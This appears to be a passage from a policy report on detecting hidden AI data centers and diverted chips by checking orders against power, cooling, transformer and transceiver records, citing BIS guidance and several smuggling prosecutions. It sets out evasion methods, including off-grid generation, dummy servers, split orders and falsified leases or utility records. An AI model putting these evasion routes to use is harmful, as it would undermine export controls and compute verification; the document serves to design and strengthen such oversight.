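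**On-site generation.** A data center with its own generators may not appear in utility records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a fairly simple way to avoid power monitoring at any scale. Parshall's analysis leaves out fully off-grid sites. It estimates that about 50 US industrial sites are large enough to hide 20,000 H100s, which would use about 32 megawatts, behind their existing demand. About half of these sites generate their own power. A refinery that diverted some of its power to computing would have to export less electricity or cut production, and either change might show up in official statistics.

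More efficient chips would force regulators to search among smaller and more numerous electricity customers. For example, two liquid-cooled servers with Nvidia's newer GB200 chips could match 16 H100s while drawing about 15 kilowatts instead of 26.

### Keeping AI chips apart from other computing

Ordinary servers in the same building make a meter harder to interpret. If they use 20 megawatts and their demand varies by 5 percent, the variation is 1 megawatt, as much power as about 1,000 H100-equivalents use. Other computing can also trigger alarms. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time when the GPU did undeclared work unrelated to AI.

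One proposed remedy is to house AI chips separately from other computing. If the chips had their own building, or at least their own power supply, inspectors could compare meter readings directly with the chips' declared work. Scher and Thiergart recommend starting early to centralize and track AI chips, and suggest excluding other chips from monitoring. Of the eight sets of proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only MIRI's draft agreement would require countries to consolidate AI chips in monitored facilities.

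Separation would be expensive for companies that now mix AI servers with storage and web services. Energy per operation would also still vary, so an operator could run declared work efficiently and use the saved energy for something else. Scher and Thiergart consider it "likely difficult" to classify work from power measurements when a government is trying to deceive inspectors, though temporary access to the operator's code could help. They expect keeping track of chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centers. Separation could also support chip tracking, because having an AI chip in an ordinary server room would be a violation.

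## Checking chip orders against a data center's power and cooling

Power and cooling records are much more useful for checking one known address than for finding a hidden data center among thousands of ordinary buildings. If a company orders 10,000 AI chips for a building that can power only 2,000, most of the chips are probably going somewhere else. Since May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has advised chip sellers to look for such mismatches.

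### The BIS guidance of May 2025

On May 13, 2025, as the Trump administration abandoned the AI diffusion framework, BIS published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which describes 11 red flags. Most concern the buyer, such as a company that first ordered advanced chips after the October 2022 controls, or one whose only address is a home. The tenth applies when a data center "does not or cannot affirm" that it has enough power, cooling or space to run the chips on order.

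BIS also recommends checks on new customers, especially those outside a group of mostly allied countries. It advises sellers to ask the data center for a written attestation that the company using the chips is allowed to operate there and that the site can run that type of server. BIS considers it best practice to also visit the site or have independent certified auditors confirm the attestation.

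BIS says that sites with 10 megawatts or more for AI servers deserve additional scrutiny because they could rent Chinese companies enough computing power to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. By the usual rule of thumb, 10 megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A seller therefore has to worry both that chips ordered for a site with too little power may be moved elsewhere and that chips at a site with a lot of power may be used by a forbidden customer.

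Sellers do not have to collect an attestation or visit anyone. The law firm A&O Shearman describes these steps as recommendations that are more specific than earlier BIS advice. But an older, binding rule forbids a company to go ahead with a sale if it has "knowledge" that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that a violation is highly likely, and BIS can infer knowledge when a seller deliberately avoids the facts.

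The guidance gives BIS a way to prove such knowledge. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), ignoring a red flag may be evidence that the seller had reason to know of a violation. Another firm, Hughes Hubbard, saw the May 2025 announcements as groundwork for more cases based on "high probability". A seller who learns that a site has no power and ships anyway therefore takes a serious legal risk. Never asking is safer, although BIS warns companies not to "self-blind".

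### Cases in which the site could not run the servers

The clearest example is a Taiwanese case over servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted employees of Nvidia, Supermicro and several Taiwanese companies, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). A reseller called Flying Tiger had ordered 130 servers, supposedly for a data center run by Chief Telecom. Prosecutors say the defendants knew that the site lacked the electricity and bandwidth for them.

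Nvidia and Supermicro already required their staff to inspect the site for orders of more than eight servers, which should have caught this. According to The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026), the Nvidia manager and a Supermicro employee took unsuspecting colleagues to a data center and hid the fact that Flying Tiger had never leased enough space. The manager then reported the inspection as complete. Of the 130 servers, 74 went to Chinese buyers, some through Indonesia or Japan, and the authorities seized the other 56 in Taiwan.

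Prosecutors now cite the missing infrastructure in their case, but it did not stop the sale, and neither outlet reports that it prompted the investigation. One of the accused is a project manager at Chief Telecom, and a data center's attestation is weak evidence if the person who arranges it is part of the scheme. The order was also far below the size at which BIS recommends additional scrutiny, since 130 servers at about 14 kilowatts each would need less than 2 megawatts before cooling.

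The Supermicro case in New York is much larger. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged two Supermicro employees and a broker over the sale of $2.5 billion of servers to a front company in Southeast Asia. As the front company's purchases grew, Supermicro's compliance staff held shipments and ordered audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the defendants responded by arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping produce false leases that made it appear the front company had enough data center capacity.

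They also allegedly set up thousands of dummy servers in a rented warehouse, first for a company audit in August 2025 and later for a US government inspection. The broker and an accomplice used a hair dryer to move serial number stickers onto the dummies before the government inspection, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. During another inspection, an auditor who should have been on site was being entertained elsewhere at the front company's expense, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*. These are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

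A dummy server can carry a real serial number, but it draws no power. If the servers cost $300,000 to $500,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy 5,000 to 8,300 of them, which would need roughly 50 to 85 megawatts, not counting cooling. The local utility would know whether the front company had a connection that large. The front company could have said the servers were still in storage, but then an auditor could have asked why it kept buying more.

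Customs records can reveal a mismatch between the chips a company imports and the chips seen in its data centers, as happened with the Singaporean company Megaspeed. From its launch in 2023 through November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware with 136,000 GPUs, more than half of them from the recent Blackwell generation, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records cited by Crypto News Navigator. But Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs when they visited its data centers. Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory* credits Bloomberg with the discovery.

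At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 136,000 GPUs would need about 177 megawatts before cooling. Megaspeed's leases and electricity bills would show whether it ever had that much power. US authorities have since confirmed a criminal investigation into the company and say Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). In December 2026, prosecutors charged three technology executives over a smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed, according to Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026).

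In all these cases, people looked for servers and checked documents. They could have obtained evidence from a utility, which would have been harder to fake, but nobody is known to have stopped a shipment because of such evidence.

### A worked example with 10,000 chips

Suppose a company declares that it has 10,000 H100s at one site. An inspector can calculate roughly what else the site should have.

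**Memory.** Each H100 has five working stacks of HBM:

*10,000 × 5 = 50,000 stacks*

The memory stacks arrive inside the chips, so the data center has no purchase records for them. The figure is useful mainly for comparing Nvidia's chip sales with its memory purchases.

**Transceivers.** An H100 usually has a 400-gigabit network connection. Two layers of 64-port switches can connect at most 64 × 64 ÷ 2 = 2,048 GPUs at full speed, so this cluster needs three layers. With 800-gigabit modules at the switches, that means 3.5 transceivers per GPU, as in the earlier three-layer example:

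*10,000 × 3.5 = 35,000 transceivers*

**Electrical load.** The chips fill 1,250 servers, which draw up to 10.2 kilowatts each, or 12.75 megawatts in total. Assume that storage and other computing equipment add 14 percent, as at the first cluster of Colossus 2, and that cooling and other overheads add 30 percent, the middle of Epoch AI's usual range:

*12.75 × 1.14 × 1.3 = 18.9 megawatts*

**Cooling.** Without the 30 percent, the computing equipment draws 14.5 megawatts. The chillers at Colossus 2 could each support about 1.65 megawatts of such equipment:

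*14.5 ÷ 1.65 = 8.8, or nine chillers*

**Transformers.** A 2,500 kVA distribution transformer supplies about 1.78 megawatts if 95 percent of the power does useful work and the operator runs it at 75 percent of capacity:

*18.9 ÷ 1.78 = 10.6, or 11 transformers*

Now suppose the purchase records show 22 transformers. The extra 11 could supply another 19.6 megawatts, enough for more than 10,000 undeclared H100s.

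There are also several innocent explanations. Many operators build two power paths, each able to carry the whole load, so that the computers keep running if one fails. This alone would double the number of transformers. An operator might have ordered early for a second hall because waiting times are long. Or the rest of the building could contain ordinary servers for storage and websites.

The table shows what other records would contain in each case. Chips rarely draw their maximum power, so the average load is based on Parshall's estimate that 16 H100s use 26 kilowatts with cooling.

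| Use of the extra transformers | Average load | Chillers | 400- and 800-gigabit transceivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second power path | 16 megawatts | 9 | 35,000 |
| Hall that has not opened | 16 megawatts | 9 to 18 | 35,000 |
| Ordinary servers | Up to 32 megawatts | Up to 18 | About 35,000 |
| 10,000 undeclared H100s | 32 megawatts | 18 | 70,000 |

Metered electricity use puts the tightest limit on how many undeclared chips a site could be running. If the site averages 16 megawatts for several months, it can't be running another 10,000 H100s alongside the declared ones, however many transformers it owns. But a 10 percent error in the expected load is 1.6 megawatts, enough for about 1,000 H100s. An operator could also power hidden chips from generators that bypass the meter, or run them while declared chips sit idle.

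If the meter shows 32 megawatts, the inspector has to find out what the other servers are. Transceiver purchases would help identify them, but an evader could avoid or hide those purchases, so the inspector would still have to look inside the racks.

Inspectors can seek an explanation for a mismatch before accusing anyone. For ambiguous findings under an international agreement, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate more closely, and only later demand more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the cluster, or partial penalties.

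The BIS red flag concerns the opposite mismatch, in which a site has too little power for the chips ordered. If the same company had ordered 10,000 H100s for a site with only 5 megawatts, it could run about 2,600 of them. A power shortfall is much stronger evidence than a surplus of transformers, because a company may have many reasons to buy spare equipment, but chips can't run without electricity.

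The main innocent explanation for ordering more chips than a site can power is a delay in getting electricity. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2025 that chips might sit in inventory because the company lacked powered buildings for them. Fortune (2025) reported that a data center Digital Realty applied to build in Santa Clara, California, in 2019 was still an empty shell about six years later, waiting for electricity, and that a 48-megawatt project nearby was also vacant. A seller could therefore ask when the power will arrive, confirm the date with the utility, and deliver the chips in stages.

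The calculation also has a wide margin of error. If the servers draw only 8 kilowatts each and cooling adds 20 percent, 10,000 H100s need 13.7 megawatts. A company with 18.9 megawatts could plausibly claim to have room for 13,800 chips, order that many, install 10,000 and divert the rest.

It could divert even more by ordering from several sellers. Suppose the company shows the same lease to three server makers and orders 10,000 chips from each. Each order matches the building's power and cooling, but the building can run only a third of the total. No seller can discover this alone, because each knows only its own sales.

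### Reports from equipment sellers

A regulator could find such duplicate orders if sellers reported their orders to one office. The reports could cover transformers, chillers and transceivers as well as chips, so the office could compare the orders.

In their plan for verifying international agreements, Baker and colleagues list information from data center suppliers as one of 15 supplementary methods, outside their six main layers of verification. They consider these methods either very limited in scope or clearly possible to evade. They still expect them to help, partly because evading them takes effort that other people may notice. For example, an operator who builds underwater to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such projects, and its employees could report the plan.

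They also prefer counting AI chips to measuring electricity, because electricity has many other uses. Reports about electrical transformers would therefore work best as a check on a chip registry, not as a replacement for one.

Anti-money-laundering law is an existing model for reporting rules. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, whether or not they look suspicious. They must also report suspicious transactions, without telling the customer. Splitting a deposit to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold is a crime.

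A similar system for data centers could have equipment makers automatically report every order above a certain size, for example enough transformers, chillers or coolant distribution units for 5 megawatts. They would also report smaller orders that looked odd, such as a rush order from a new company that would not say where it planned to install the equipment.

Suppose a property company buys 11 transformers, an engineering contractor buys nine chillers, and a trading company buys 35,000 transceivers. Each order looks ordinary to its seller. But if all three orders go to the same address, and no one has declared AI chips there, the regulator has good reason to visit.

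Part of this system already exists for banks, but similar reporting for transformers and chillers is still only an idea. In 2023, the Treasury and BIS asked banks to put a special label on reports of suspected export control evasion. A bank may notice something the server maker cannot see, such as a company in China paying for servers that a company in Malaysia ordered.

Experience with banks also suggests two problems. Companies that face penalties for missing suspicious activity tend to report too much, and most of these reports would be false alarms. Companies may also drop whole groups of customers to avoid the risk of penalties. After the Taiwanese case, Nvidia removed more than half of its Asian customers from its list of approved buyers, according to The Next Web. Many of them had probably done nothing wrong.

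### Who holds the records

The records for one data center are spread over many companies, and most of them contain information that would interest a competitor.

| Record | Who holds it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and server orders | Nvidia, server makers, distributors | Size and timing of the next cluster |
| Leases | Data center landlords | Rent, power limits and room to expand |
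| Transceiver orders | Module makers, distributors | Network design |
| Transformer and cooling orders | Manufacturers, building contractors | Location and likely opening date |
| Meter readings | Utilities | How busy the site is |

Landlords may be the most useful source of information on smaller clusters. They usually rent space by the kilowatt, so a lease states how much power the tenant can use. They can also remove tenants they suspect of wrongdoing. Bain Capital's data center business removed Megaspeed over allegations that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips for illegal distribution, according to The Next Web's *Taiwan moves to detain three over alleged illegal high-end AI server exports*.

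Utilities have the most reliable figures, but developers often have them sign nondisclosure agreements. A chip seller cannot override these agreements, but a regulator might be able to. In the example above, the regulator could ask the utility only whether it can supply 19 megawatts to that address, and pass only the yes or no answer to the chip seller.

Secrecy is a smaller obstacle to reporting who owns chips than to reporting what the chips are used for. Baker and colleagues point out that a list of clusters contains no model weights or algorithms, which are an AI company's most valuable secrets. A rival state could use the list to choose military targets, but the researchers note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same risk.

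### How buyers can defeat the check

Front companies are common in US smuggling cases. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes four cases, filed between November 2025 and October 2026, that together charged 11 people. In each case, a front company bought the hardware from a US supplier, and someone later diverted it. One of the buyers was a Tampa company called Janford Realtor.

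Asking buyers about their power supply would quickly expose a real estate company with no data center, but it would work less well on a buyer with a believable business. In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). A shell company can also rent a few racks in a real data center and use the address for a much larger order. Prosecutors describe a similar scheme in Taiwan.

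The seller's own staff may have a reason to help a buyer get past the check, since they gain from the sale. By late 2024, Nvidia had reportedly asked Supermicro and Dell to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers (Fortune, 2025), but the alleged schemes at Supermicro continued. An auditor the regulator chooses and pays would be harder to influence than one from the sales team.

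A buyer could divide 10,000 chips among ten sites that each draw about 1.9 megawatts. Each site would be well below 10 megawatts, and its equipment orders would fall below a reporting limit of 5 megawatts. Making splitting illegal would deter some companies, but regulators would still have to discover that the orders were connected. They could look for shared owners, bank accounts, installers or delivery addresses. Lowering the limit to 1 megawatt would cover each site, but it would also require reports on many ordinary buildings.

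BIS can punish a seller that ignores its rules, but it can't make a foreign utility hand over its records. Some governments have an interest in helping. According to Fortune (2025), Malaysia had a task force working on tighter data center rules in March 2025, after US officials raised concerns about chips passing through the country. Others have no matching controls to enforce. The Next Web reports that AI chips are not on the European Union's export control list because Russia vetoed their addition in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the international group whose members agree on such lists.

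A reporting system would also miss sales by Chinese equipment makers, which have no reason to report to Washington. If a government wanted the chips for itself and had its utility falsify the records, the seller would need evidence from outside that government's control, such as a recent satellite image showing whether the site has any chillers.
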